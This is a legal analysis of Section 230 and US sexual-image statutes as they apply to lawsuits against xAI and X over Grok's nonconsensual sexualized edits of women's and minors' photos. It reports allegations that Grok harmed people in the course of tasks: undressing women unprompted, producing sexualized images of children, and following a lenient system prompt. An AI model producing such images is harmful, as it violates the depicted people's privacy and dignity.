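Congress passed Section 230 in 1996. Its main rule, in subsection (c)(1), forbids courts to treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information if "another information content provider" supplied it. *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, the law's official text in the U.S. Code, defines such a provider in subsection (f)(3) as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" provided online.

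The words "in part" mean that two parties can both be creators of the same content. Showing that a user helped create a picture is therefore not enough to protect xAI if xAI was also partly responsible for creating it.

Courts break the rule into three requirements. Judge Danielle Forrest (2025), in *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc*, listed them for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The law protects:

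- a provider or user of an online service
- whom the plaintiff wants to treat as a publisher or speaker
- of information that someone else provided.

The company has to show that it meets all three. Courts decide whether a plaintiff is treating a company as a publisher by looking at what she thinks it should have done. If it could have done that only by checking or removing what users post, she is treating it as a publisher. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let two parents sue Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, which their son had used shortly before a fatal car crash. Section 230 did not apply because Snap could have changed the filter without checking or removing anyone's messages.

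The leading case on who provided the information is a 2008 decision about Roommates.com, a site for people looking for shared housing. The site made users state their preferences about a roommate's sex, sexual orientation and family status by choosing from set answers. Fair housing groups sued, arguing that this broke anti-discrimination laws. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the Ninth Circuit decided that the site had become something like a co-developer of the answers it required. But the site could keep its protection for neutral tools, such as a comment field where users wrote whatever they liked.

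The judges asked whether a site "materially contributes" to what makes the content illegal, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2008) explained. The Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council, et al v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008) gives an example that is quite close to photo editing. A website that corrects the spelling in a user's message keeps its protection, but it loses that protection if it deletes the word "not" from a statement that somebody did not steal an artwork, because the edit turns an innocent message into a libel.

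The same court has protected software that sorts or recommends what users post. In 2019 it ruled for a website whose algorithms had steered a user toward posts about illegal drugs. In 2025 it protected the dating app Grindr against a claim that its matching tool had created opportunities for sexual abuse. Forrest cited both decisions for examples of neutral tools.

### The test applied to one picture

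The South Carolina woman's photo showed her fully clothed. Suppose a stranger replied with "put her in a bikini", Grok made the picture, and Grok's account posted it under her photo.

xAI probably counts as an online service. The definition covers systems that give many users access to a server, and it includes providers of software that can filter, choose, analyze, search or translate content. Grok does several of these things. But the list doesn't mention creating content. The plaintiffs could argue from this that Congress was thinking of software that handles material somebody else has already made.

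A victim who sues because Grok's account posted the picture is treating the company as a publisher, so xAI would meet that requirement too. xAI might not meet it if the victim claims that Grok is a badly designed product, since that claim may resemble the one about Snapchat's filter.

The remaining requirement is that someone else provided the information. The woman provided the original photo and the stranger provided the request, but she is suing over the picture of herself in a bikini, which Grok generated. The stranger chose her as the target and decided what she should wear, so the stranger and Grok both contributed to what makes the picture unlawful. That is enough for the plaintiffs if the court considers Grok's contribution material.

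Grok's own account posted the picture, which also helps the plaintiffs because it makes xAI look less like a host. But this probably won't decide the matter, because Section 230 protects publishing other people's material. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the material was partly Grok's.

X Corp. may have a better defense than xAI because it could argue that xAI is "another" content provider and that X only displayed what xAI's model had made. X Corp. might then escape liability for the same picture even if xAI did not. Al-Khatahtbeh's allegation that Grok is a feature of X itself may be meant to prevent this. The two companies' common ownership may help her a little, but US law normally treats companies in the same group as separate. The January class action, at least in its original form, avoids the problem because it named only xAI's companies.

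### Private images and other companies' apps

South Carolina Roe's images never appeared on X, according to KQED. xAI's part in making a picture is the same whether Grok posts it publicly or returns it to one user. Section 230 may fit even less well when Grok returns the picture privately, because the victim isn't complaining about a post on a social network.

If the user then posts the picture on Discord, Discord can use the ordinary defense of a host. xAI published nothing there, so it would argue that it isn't responsible for what a customer later did with the picture. Section 230 doesn't settle that argument, which is about who caused the harm.

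If a user uploaded the picture to X instead, X Corp. would look like any other host, even though its sister company, xAI, made the picture. X Corp.'s liability for the same picture could therefore depend on whether Grok's account or a user posted it. That distinction probably matters less for xAI.

The Tennessee teenagers' images came from another company's app, which makes it harder to say who created them. If the app sent its requests to xAI's servers, xAI's model generated the images just as it does for Grok's own users, and the argument that xAI created them is about as strong. xAI could respond that it sold a general tool to a business, which designed the app and dealt with the user. That response would be stronger if the app added its own hidden instructions, such as one to remove clothing. But because of the words "in part", a court could treat both companies as creators.

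Stability AI, the other defendant in that case, may not be able to use Section 230. When people run its models on their own computers, the company generates nothing and gives nobody access to a server, so it may not count as an online service under Section 230. The teenagers' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser also allege that Stability AI trained its models on abuse material and released them without adequate safeguards. These claims are about how the company built and released a product, and do not obviously treat it as a publisher.

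### Author or tool?

St. Clair's lawyers stated the victims' view in her complaint, which The Verge quoted: "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation." The model has to make up the body under the clothes, the skin, the fabric and the lighting, so it creates every pixel of the alteration. xAI trained the model, runs it and decides which requests it should refuse. On X, users could not approve the result before it was posted.

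Law professor Eugene Volokh made a similar argument about text in *Large Libel Models?* (2023). In his view, an AI company materially contributes to a libel if its program produces a false accusation from sources that contain none. Grok likewise produced sexual images from photos in which the women were dressed.

The plaintiffs can also point to xAI's own policy on nudity. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduced a January 14 post in which Musk wrote that, when a user had enabled adult content, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones. The post shows that the company decided what kind of sexual pictures its product would make, but it also supports xAI's claim that it meant to exclude real people. Berger Montague's allegation that spicy mode undressed women when nobody had asked is more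 damaging, if true, because xAI could hardly attribute that nudity to the user.

The defense starts from the fact that Grok makes a picture only when somebody asks for one. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, argue that what a generative tool produces depends on the user's input, and that the tool works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. They were writing about tools for advertisers, but the argument easily applies to Grok, since the same model handles a request to put a friend in a Santa hat and a request to put a stranger in lingerie.

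The fact that software produced the pixels also can't be enough to make an image the company's content. Ordinary photo-editing software invents detail when it sharpens a blurred face or fills in a background, and few people would say its makers created every fake produced with it. *Authorbots* (2023), by law professor Derek Bambauer and computer scientist Mihai Surdeanu, argues that Section 230 would protect the companies behind services like ChatGPT in many cases, and that this would generally be good.

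xAI can add an argument from the law's purpose. Before 1996, some courts had held services liable for what they missed when they tried to remove offensive posts, which gave them a reason not to try. Congress wanted to change that. xAI could say that its filters are the kind of effort the law was meant to encourage, and that the plaintiffs want to punish it because the filters failed. This is less persuasive when the filters were supposed to catch the company's own product doing something wrong, and not a stranger's upload.

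The plaintiffs' reading seems to fit the words of the law better, at least for pictures that Grok's account posted, because Grok made new pictures rather than finding existing ones as a search engine does. But the material contribution test depends on who contributed to the illegality, and the user did supply the illegal idea. A judge who thinks the idea matters more than the execution could side with xAI.

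### A ruling about AI-written advertisements

The closest ruling so far came in *Bouck v. Meta*, a stock fraud case. The plaintiffs had lost money to scammers who talked up a Chinese penny stock and found their victims through ads on Facebook and Instagram. In one ad, the television investor Kevin O'Leary appeared to promote a private group for stock tips. The plaintiffs alleged that the scammers had made some of the ads with Meta's tools, including Advantage+ Creative, which uses generative AI to write text and produce images.

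On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss a case against Meta on Section 230 grounds. His court, the federal court for the Northern District of California, also has several of the Grok suits. *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), a 43(B)log post by the law professor Rebecca Tushnet, describes a test that impressed him. A Reuters journalist asked Meta's tool for an ad about making 10% a week. It generated several, including one with a line the journalist had not suggested about escaping life from paycheck to paycheck with a "proven system".

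Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had provided the content. Seeborg answered that a service may organize what users give it, but not create the information itself. He accepted that the tool needed the scammers' "inspiration" to produce its text, but wrote, "that language is still the creation of Meta." The law professor Eric Goldman writes in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2026) that the ruling can be read to mean that Section 230 does not cover anything new that a model produces.

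On that reading, xAI would lose the argument over almost every picture in these cases. xAI could argue that these pictures are different because Meta's tool added false promises of its own, while Grok generally produced what the user asked for, such as a picture of a woman in a bikini. The plaintiffs could reply that the user made the request in words, which alone would not have shown anyone a picture of the victim.

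Seeborg decided a second case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, on the same day, this time in Meta's favor. John Suddeth and Sara Perkins, two financial advisers from Florida, had sued because scammers used their likenesses in fake ads, which makes them more like Grok's victims than the investors in *Bouck* are. But they complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, not that its AI had made them. Seeborg held that the scammers alone had chosen to use the advisers' likenesses, and that the tools for spreading the ads were neutral. xAI can make a similar argument that its users chose the women in the photos, although its model then made the pictures. The advisers amended their complaint, and on May 21 Meta again asked the judge to dismiss it, according to The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026).

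*Bouck* is a fairly weak precedent. Seeborg had to assume the allegations were true, so he never found that Meta's tools had made the ads. Other judges don't have to follow him, and the Ninth Circuit may never review the issue, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) pointed out.

The investors also lost in the end. Seeborg dismissed their case on June 11 because a federal law bars many state-law suits over false statements that led people to buy securities. They had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to create the ads, but that meant they were suing over Meta's own statements about a stock. The securities law doesn't threaten the claims of Grok's victims, but they may face a similar difficulty. If a court decides that the pictures are xAI's own, xAI could claim free-speech protection for them.

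Another judge in that court had accepted such an argument before Seeborg did. In *Forrest v. Meta*, a 2024 case unrelated to Judge Forrest, the court accepted that Meta might lose its protection because its tools had optimized the look of fraudulent ads. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* reports that Judge P. Casey Pitts made that decision. He now has the January class action against xAI. Grok's alleged part in making the pictures is much larger than Meta's was in designing those ads, so the plaintiffs have reason to be pleased with their judge. He could still decide that a chatbot that follows users' instructions is different.

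*Bouck* may also affect claims that require xAI to have acted knowingly. Meta argued that no employee knew the ads were fraudulent, because software had screened them. Seeborg called this response "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use software for the job. He thought Meta might even have learned of the fraud when a scammer typed the request into its AI tool. Tushnet criticized this part of the decision because she thinks it lets a general awareness of fraud count as knowledge of a particular fraud. If other judges agree with Seeborg, xAI will benefit less from arguing that no employee saw the pictures.

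### Two cases about pictures that users uploaded

X won rulings in two unrelated cases, both known as *Doe v. X Corp.* Both rulings concern real recordings that users had uploaded, so they are less relevant to images generated by Grok.

In the Texas case, a man who makes pornography for the subscription site OnlyFans and for several studios sued after a stranger copied his material onto X. He also alleged that X had passed it on to xAI. He relied on a federal law that lets people sue over disclosure of their intimate images but excludes commercial pornography unless it was produced by force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion. He argued that the exception applied because the stranger had gained access to his work by fraud. Chief Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *X and XXX (But No XX)*, because that reading would have left almost nothing of the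 exclusion. He added that Section 230 barred the claims anyway, since a third party had posted the material.

Grok hadn't made or altered any of those images, so O'Connor didn't have to decide who creates an AI picture. But his court is in the part of Texas where xAI wants to fight some of these cases. Judges there don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit's Roommates.com decision, and O'Connor quoted earlier rulings that describe the law's protection as broad.

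The California case concerned two boys. A trafficker got nude images from them when one was 13, then blackmailed them into making more. A video later appeared on Twitter, as X was then called. One of the boys reported it and sent identification, but Twitter told him it had reviewed the posts and found no violation of its policies. It removed them nine days after his first report, and only after the Department of Homeland Security intervened. By then the posts had more than 150,000 views.

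Even on those facts, Forrest and two other judges held in August 2025 that Section 230 protected Twitter from much of the lawsuit. The boys could not sue it for leaving the video up while it reviewed their reports, or for search features that helped people find such material, because both claims concerned what a publisher does with other people's content.

This makes it particularly important for Al-Khatahtbeh to show that the pictures were the companies' own content. If a court decides that they were the users' content, she probably can't recover money for X's delay in removing them, however often she complained. If they were the companies' content, Section 230 does not protect the companies from claims over the delay. Forrest wrote that a service has no immunity when it spreads content it created.

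The boys did win on two points. They could sue over a reporting system that allegedly made child abuse material too hard to report, because Twitter could improve the system without monitoring anyone's posts. They could also sue over Twitter's failure to report the video promptly to NCMEC once it knew of the video. Jane Doe 4 could try to use the second point, since she complains about gaps in xAI's report on her stepfather. Her argument would be harder, because xAI did send a report, and the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the boys' claims were valid under California law.

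The boys asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Florida and 16 other states, NCMEC and Senator Josh Hawley filed briefs. The justices turned down the petition on May 18, 2026, according to the Court's docket for No. 25-949, *John Doe, et al., Petitioners v. X Corp* (2026). The refusal leaves the Ninth Circuit's ruling in force, but it does not mean that the justices agreed with it.

### The exceptions

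Some claims can go ahead even when the content is somebody else's. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* lists exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property law, and certain laws on communications privacy and sex trafficking. None of these exceptions gives Grok's victims an easy way around Section 230 immunity.

The exception for criminal law lets prosecutors bring charges, but a civil lawsuit based on a crime can still be blocked. The two boys also sued Twitter under the federal law that lets victims of child sexual abuse material claim damages, and the Tennessee teenagers rely on the same law. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the boys' claim in 2023 because it too was about Twitter's failure to keep out what other people had posted. The teenagers therefore need to persuade the court that xAI helped to make the images, as well as that the images were criminal.

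Congress added the exception for sex trafficking in 2018. It allows victims to sue a company under the federal trafficking law, but in the Ninth Circuit they must show that the company's own conduct broke the criminal ban. The boys argued that Twitter had knowingly earned advertising money from the video. Forrest held that turning a blind eye was not enough, and that general advertising income was too loosely connected to the trafficking. Grok's victims could say that xAI charged users directly for making images, at least after the restriction in January. But making a fake picture is not trafficking in itself, so they would still have to prove trafficking, which for a child generally means involvement in commercial sex.

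The OnlyFans creator also invoked the exception for intellectual property, arguing that somebody owns the copyright in every original photo. O'Connor replied that the exception covers only claims under laws that directly protect an established federal right, such as a copyright, patent or trademark. The law on intimate images protects privacy, so claims under it don't qualify, whoever owns the pictures.

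A victim could bring an actual copyright claim if she owned the copyright in the photo, as people usually do with their own selfies. None of Al-Khatahtbeh's seven claims is a copyright claim. Many other victims couldn't bring one because copyright normally belongs to whoever took the picture. In the first Arkansas case, the copyright owner may well be the photographer accused of making the abuse images.

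Section 230 has no general exception for state laws and overrides those that conflict with it. This could matter for new laws against nudification, such as the Minnesota law that xAI has sued to block, according to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026).

### No quick appeal for xAI

By early December there were no reports that xAI had asked a court to dismiss a Grok image case under Section 230. It may have filed a motion that the press missed, or it may be waiting for the courts to decide where the cases should be heard. In March, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) suggested that the Tennessee teenagers' case might test the law.

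xAI has already begun to blame users in court, however. In its first lawsuit against one of them, it alleged that he had engineered prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards, as The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* reported. If the company can prove that, it may help to show that the user was the main author of those pictures. It would be much less help with the public replies on X, where AI Forensics found that plain requests were enough.

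If xAI raises Section 230 in California and loses, it will normally have to wait to appeal. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), decided on August 10, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel dismissed appeals by Meta and TikTok in a large group of cases about harm to young users. The trial judge had let some of the claims go forward, and Meta argued that it had a right to appeal immediately because Section 230 made it immune.

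The judges distinguished two kinds of immunity. Some laws give a defendant the right to avoid a lawsuit entirely. An early appeal makes sense in those cases because a trial would destroy that right. Section 230 is only a defense to liability, so if a trial judge wrongly rejects it, an appeals court can correct the mistake after the final judgment. The court admitted that its earlier opinions had used the word "immunity" loosely.

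A company can still ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early, but the judge can refuse, as happened to Meta in part of the same litigation. Without permission, xAI would have to exchange evidence with the victims before any appeals court considered whether Grok's pictures are xAI's own content, which would put pressure on it to settle. If the trial judge instead accepted the defense and dismissed the whole case, the victims could appeal immediately. The Ninth Circuit may therefore consider the question sooner if xAI wins in the trial court.

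The August ruling does not bind courts in Texas, so xAI could still argue for an immediate appeal in a case that moved there. In 2016, the Tenth Circuit, which covers several states in the middle of the country, reached the same conclusion as the August ruling. The Ninth Circuit found no other appeals court that had directly decided the point.

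## Which laws on sexual images let victims sue the maker?

Even if courts decide that Grok's pictures are xAI's own content, a victim still needs a law that makes the company pay. Several US laws let people sue over sexual images, but legislators wrote most of them with other defendants in mind, such as a man who posts nude photos of an ex-girlfriend or someone who trades recordings of abused children. No court appears to have decided how any of these laws applies to Grok.

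### California's deepfake law

Al-Khatahtbeh's first claim relies on section 1708.86 of California's Civil Code. It covers realistic pictures, made or altered by computer, that show a real person nude or in a sexual act. The person in the picture can sue a company or an individual who:

- created the picture and intentionally disclosed it
- intentionally disclosed a picture that someone else had created
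- knowingly helped another person to do one of these things, or recklessly aided them.

In the first two cases, she must also prove that the defendant knew, or reasonably should have known, that she had not consented or that she was a minor when the picture was made.

California rewrote the section shortly before the Grok scandal. The governor signed the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) on October 13, 2025, and new state laws normally take effect the following January 1. Mamdani's inauguration was on that day, so the new version should apply to Grok's edits of Al-Khatahtbeh's photo. The old version would apply to the Tennessee teenagers' pictures, which date from 2025.

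The new version expressly includes images. The old one covered "audiovisual" works, which left room to argue that a still picture did not count. Someone who discloses a picture they did not create is now liable if they should have known that the person in it had not consented. Before, they were liable only if they actually knew.

Al-Khatahtbeh could therefore meet the section's requirements even if the court finds that X users created the pictures, because Grok's account still posted them. But the section exempts anything that Section 230 protects, so she would probably still have to show that the companies helped create them.

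Victims should be able to show easily that they didn't consent, because the section accepts only a signed, written agreement that describes the material. Posting a selfie on X is not consent. xAI could hardly have assumed that such agreements existed, since most requests to Grok on X were replies to other people's posts.

The section fits images that Grok returns privately to one user in the app less well. To disclose a picture means to "publish, make available, or distribute to the public", which describes Grok's replies on X. A plaintiff could argue that "to the public" does not limit "make available" and that one recipient is enough, but the more natural reading is that it applies to all three verbs. On that reading, a victim whose picture stayed private would have no claim under this section. If the user later published it, she would have to show that xAI knowingly or recklessly helped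 him do so.

### Nudification services and their suppliers

The 2025 amendments also have special rules for a "deepfake pornography service", meaning a website, app or other service whose primary purpose is to make such pictures. The section treats the service's owner as having created and intentionally disclosed the pictures. It also presumes the owner knew there was no consent, unless the owner can produce written agreement from the person depicted. Terms that forbid users to make nonconsensual pictures are no defense.

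These rules would remove most of the victims' difficulties, but they probably don't apply to Grok, because people also use it to answer questions and make ordinary pictures. The plaintiffs could argue that Grok Imagine, or its spicy mode, is a separate service with its own primary purpose, but they would then need evidence of what most people used it for. CCDH's estimate would not help much, because it covers the reply bot on X and includes swimwear images.

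The section also covers companies that keep deepfake pornography services running. A victim or a public prosecutor can send a supplier evidence that one of its customers is such a service. If the supplier does not stop serving that customer within 30 days, the section presumes that it is knowingly or recklessly helping. A court can allow more time for a police investigation.

This rule could matter for xAI's alleged sale of Grok's image model to other companies. It comes too late for the Tennessee teenagers, who have not sued under this section and whose pictures were made before the rule existed. But a victim who learned today that a nudification app ran on xAI's servers could send xAI a notice and start the 30-day period. The rule would be less useful against Stability AI, which may have no service to withdraw from an app that runs a downloaded copy of its model.

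### What six images could be worth

Al-Khatahtbeh's complaint asks for $1,500 to $50,000 per violation. If Grok's account posted six pictures of one woman, about as many as the Ohio plaintiff describes, and each picture counted as a violation, the damages would be between $9,000 (6 × $1,500) and $300,000 (6 × $50,000). If the company acted with malice, the maximum would be $1.5 million (6 × $250,000).

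But the section provides victims one award "for all unauthorized acts involved in the action, with respect to any one work." It uses "per violation" for the penalties that public prosecutors can seek but not for victims' awards, so the difference looks deliberate. A company that made a picture, posted it and left it up after a complaint would owe the victim one award for that picture, not three.

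The total therefore depends on how many works there are, and on how many of them are explicit enough for the section to cover.

| How the court sees the six pictures | Works that count | Without malice | Maximum with malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate works, all showing nudity | 6 | $9,000–$300,000 | $1.5 million |
| Six separate works, two showing nudity | 2 | $3,000–$100,000 | $500,000 |
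| Six versions of one work, showing nudity | 1 | $1,500–$50,000 | $250,000 |
| Six bikini pictures | 0 | Nothing | Nothing |

California's section treats an image as a kind of visual work, so six different pictures are most naturally six works. xAI could reply that they are one work because users asked for variations on a single selfie, all within a day or two. US copyright law has almost the same phrase about "any one work", but it adds that all parts of a derivative work count as one. California's section has no such sentence, which helps the victim a little.

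A victim can choose these fixed sums instead of her proven losses at any time before the final judgment.

Malice requires that the company intended to harm Al-Khatahtbeh, or that it acted despicably, knowing harm was likely and deliberately failing to avoid it. She may find this easier to prove for the weeks after she reported the pictures than for when Grok made them.

### Federal law for child victims

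The teenagers' main claims use Masha's Law, a federal law (U.S. Code, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 2255*) that allows a person to sue if she was a victim of certain federal crimes "while a minor" and suffered an injury as a result. She can recover her actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus her lawyers' fees, and the court may add punitive damages. The law sets no deadline for suing.

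The crimes include knowingly making, distributing or possessing child sexual abuse material under section 2252A. The teenagers accuse xAI of all three, saying its servers made, sent and stored the pictures.

An altered photo can count as abuse material even if nobody touched the child. The definition covers any picture "created, adapted, or modified" so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that wholly synthetic pictures are protected speech unless they are obscene or show a real, identifiable child, as Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*. They also note that existing guidance sets no standard for how closely an AI picture must resemble someone. That should rarely be a problem when Grok has edited a photo and kept the child's face, but it could be for the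 August plaintiff if she has to rely on pictures that Grok generated from scratch.

The law gives a victim her actual losses or $150,000, without mentioning the number of pictures. News reports and some of the pleadings describe the $150,000 as a sum per violation, but one paragraph of the teenagers' own complaint says "per victim". Jane Doe 4's stepfather allegedly made about 7,000 images and videos, so she would get $150,000 under one reading and more than $1 billion under the other. A court would probably need much clearer wording to award the larger sum.

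She has another difficulty with this law, which requires her to have been a victim "while a minor". The pictures qualify even though she is now in her 20s, but Grok could not make images until about August 2024, so she must already have been an adult when it made them. The law applies whether or not the injury occurred in childhood, and she can cite that as a sign that Congress wanted to help adults. xAI can answer that this wording is about when she suffered, not when the crime took place. The August plaintiff may face the same argument over any new pictures Grok made of her.

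Both women might do better under section 2252A, which has its own right to sue and which the teenagers also cite. Anyone "aggrieved" by the crime can use it, even if she was an adult at the time. But it sets no fixed sum for damages, so the women would have to prove how much harm the pictures did.

### The trafficking claim

The teenagers have also sued under the federal trafficking law, sections 1591 and 1595 of the same title. Section 1595 lets a victim sue a business that knowingly benefited from taking part in a trafficking venture, if the business knew or should have known what the venture was doing. The victim can recover damages and lawyers' fees, but again no fixed sum. The July complaint kept this claim, according to Lieff Cabraser.

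Trafficking a minor means recruiting, enticing or obtaining a child for a commercial sex act. The teenagers' lawyers say that making, possessing and distributing the pictures were the commercial sex acts, and that xAI profited by selling access to Grok. The man allegedly traded the first girl's files for other abuse material, which helps their case because a court might accept the trade as payment.

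But the girls did not take part in any sex act. The original pictures were innocent, and a court would have to read the law very broadly to call editing them a sex act. xAI can also argue that selling a product to the public is not the same as taking part in one customer's crimes. This is probably the teenagers' weakest federal claim.

### Does the 2022 law on intimate images cover AI fakes?

In principle, adults can sue under a separate federal law. Since October 2022, the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images* has let a person sue anyone who discloses an intimate picture of them without their consent, if the defendant knew there was no consent or recklessly disregarded whether there was. The victim can recover actual losses or $150,000, plus lawyers' fees. A judge can also order the defendant to stop showing the picture and let the victim sue under a pseudonym.

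This law's definition of "disclose" includes a simple transfer and doesn't mention the public. The law might therefore cover a picture that Grok sent privately to one user, which California's section probably doesn't cover.

Yet it does not appear among the claims that ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists for St. Clair, the South Carolina woman and the Tennessee teenagers, and Al-Khatahtbeh doesn't use it either. One likely reason is doubt about whether it applies to AI images. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Action for Disclosure of Intimate Images* (2022) described its subject as "private, intimate images", often known as revenge porn. The law applies to images showing the uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple "of an identifiable individual". When Grok undresses a woman in a photo, the face is hers but the model has invented the naked body parts, so xAI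 could argue that they don't belong to any individual.

The victim's best reply is that the law's text does not require the picture to be authentic. Its definition of a visual depiction comes from the law on child abuse images and includes any data that a computer can turn into a picture. The law also requires only that the person's body appear "in whole or in part". A nudified photo usually keeps the victim's face and perhaps her arms, and people can recognize her from it.

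Both sides could also cite the *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a bill now before Congress that would add AI fakes to the 2022 law. The maker could argue that Congress would have little reason to add them if the law already covered them. Victims could point out that the bill defines a fake as a type of "intimate visual depiction", the term in the existing law, which suggests that a fake can be one. A court may not give either argument much weight, since only the Senate has passed the bill.

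### Pictures that are sexual but not explicit

The typical Grok picture of January 2026 showed a woman in a bikini, and neither California's section nor the 2022 federal law covers it. Both cover only images that show bare genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipples, or a sexual act. Lingerie doesn't qualify either, unless it is transparent or leaves one of those body parts bare.

The two laws differ over pictures of sexual fluids on a clothed person. The federal law covers bodily sexual fluids on any part of an identifiable person, while California's section covers only semen that comes directly from a man's penis onto the person pictured. A picture of a clothed woman with fluid on her face could therefore meet the federal definition but not California's.

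Al-Khatahtbeh's first claim could fail the nudity requirement, because the public accounts of her complaint don't establish whether any picture showed her nude. If none did, she would lose that claim, which is the one that offers fixed sums.

The South Carolina woman's lawyers seem to have expected this difficulty. According to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026), her claims included defective design, negligence, defamation, intrusion into private affairs and the use of her likeness. She made no claim under a law on intimate images. The claims she did make don't require her to show that she appears nude.

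However, damages under these laws can be much lower. California's law on the commercial use of a person's likeness, which she and the teenagers invoke, guarantees only $750, although a plaintiff can claim more by proving larger losses or profits. The teenagers say that xAI used their likenesses to sell Grok subscriptions. xAI could reply that it never used their pictures in advertising.

For images of children, federal law instead covers the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals or pubic area, and doesn't say that the area must be uncovered. A sexually posed picture that draws attention to a clothed girl's pubic area might count, while an ordinary bikini picture almost certainly would not. Nudity alone may not be enough either, since the exhibition has to be lascivious. On that point, the teenagers' lawyers say that the altered picture of the girl on the beach posed her in a way that was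 unnatural for a public beach, and that its only purpose was to arouse the viewer.

Lawmakers had reasons to require nudity or a sexual act. A ban on all sexualized edits would be harder to defend as a limit on free speech, and companies would find it harder to know in advance which pictures were illegal. But under this requirement, a victim's right to sue can depend on a small difference in how much clothing the picture shows, even when the user wanted to humiliate her and everyone who saw the picture understood that.

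### What did the company know, and about which picture?

Under each of these laws, a plaintiff also has to prove something about the company's state of mind.

| Law | What she must prove about the company | Fixed sum |
|---|---|---|
| California's section 1708.86 | It disclosed the picture intentionally, and knew or should have known that she had not consented | $1,500–$50,000 per work; up to $250,000 with malice |
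| Masha's Law | It knowingly made, distributed or possessed abuse material | $150,000 |
| Trafficking law | It knowingly benefited, and knew or should have known about the trafficking; the test is stricter if Section 230 applies | None |
| 2022 law on intimate images | It knew that she had not consented, or recklessly disregarded the question | $150,000 |

xAI is likely to say that no employee saw the pictures. The plaintiffs have better evidence of what the company knew in general. By the second week of January, newspapers around the world had reported on the pictures. The teenagers also allege that xAI's system prompt, the standing instructions that it gives the model, told Grok to "assume good intent" when a request mentioned "teenagers" or "girls". If that is true, xAI had thought about requests involving young people and decided to be lenient.

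General knowledge may be enough to show that xAI should have known about the lack of consent, which is all California's section requires on consent. It may also be enough to show recklessness under the 2022 law, since xAI let strangers alter other people's photos without checking whether anyone had agreed. It is much weaker evidence under Masha's Law. In criminal cases over abuse material, courts normally require proof that the defendant knew the picture was sexually explicit and showed a minor. Judge Seeborg's comments in *Bouck* suggest that some judges would not let a company avoid this requirement by leaving everything to software, but that was a fraud case.

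The company's legal position weakens once someone has told it about a particular picture. California's section counts making a picture available as disclosure, so Al-Khatahtbeh can argue that from the time she reported her pictures, X Corp. was disclosing them intentionally and knew she objected. Jane Doe 4 can make a similar argument if Grok kept making pictures for her stepfather after xAI had reported him to NCMEC.

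### The Take It Down Act gives victims no lawsuit

In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to distribute nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. Mai and colleagues note that the act doesn't criminalize creating or possessing them. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of receiving a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty.

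The Act does not give victims a right to sue. If X ignores a woman's removal request, she can complain to the FTC, but the agency decides whether to act, and she gets no damages under the Act. The duty to remove images began only in May 2026, so X was not violating it when it left pictures up in January. The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from the 2022 law, so it doesn't require X to remove a bikini picture.

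A victim might still use the Act indirectly, by citing its 48-hour deadline in a negligence claim as a measure of what a careful company does. The teenagers make a comparable argument, saying that xAI broke its duty to report abuse material to NCMEC and that this was negligence in itself. They would still have to show that the missing reports caused some of their injuries.

### What the DEFIANCE Act would add

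The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act unanimously on January 13, 2026, while the Grok scandal was still growing, as Bloomberg Law's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) reported. The bill would settle whether the 2022 law covers AI images. It would let a victim sue over an "intimate digital forgery", meaning a false intimate picture that was made or altered with software and that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. A picture labeled as fake would still count.

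The victim could sue anyone who knowingly shared the picture, held it in order to share it, or asked for it and received it. She could also sue anyone who knowingly made it, even if nobody shared it, as long as the maker knew of or recklessly ignored the lack of consent and the likelihood of harm.

The fixed sum would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the case involved sexual assault, stalking or harassment. If she claimed the company's profits instead, she would have to prove only its gross revenue, and the company would have to show its expenses and how much of the revenue came from other sources. She would have ten years to sue from when she discovered the violation or turned 18, whichever came later.

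The bill does not mention AI developers, but it allows suits against "any person", which in federal law normally includes companies. The wording also seems to fit Grok well, because it treats producing a picture and asking for one as separate acts. An X user who tagged Grok and got a picture back had "solicited and received" it, so xAI is the obvious candidate for the producer. xAI could respond that Congress was thinking of people who pay someone else to make a fake, and that a company doesn't "knowingly" produce a picture that none of its staff has seen.

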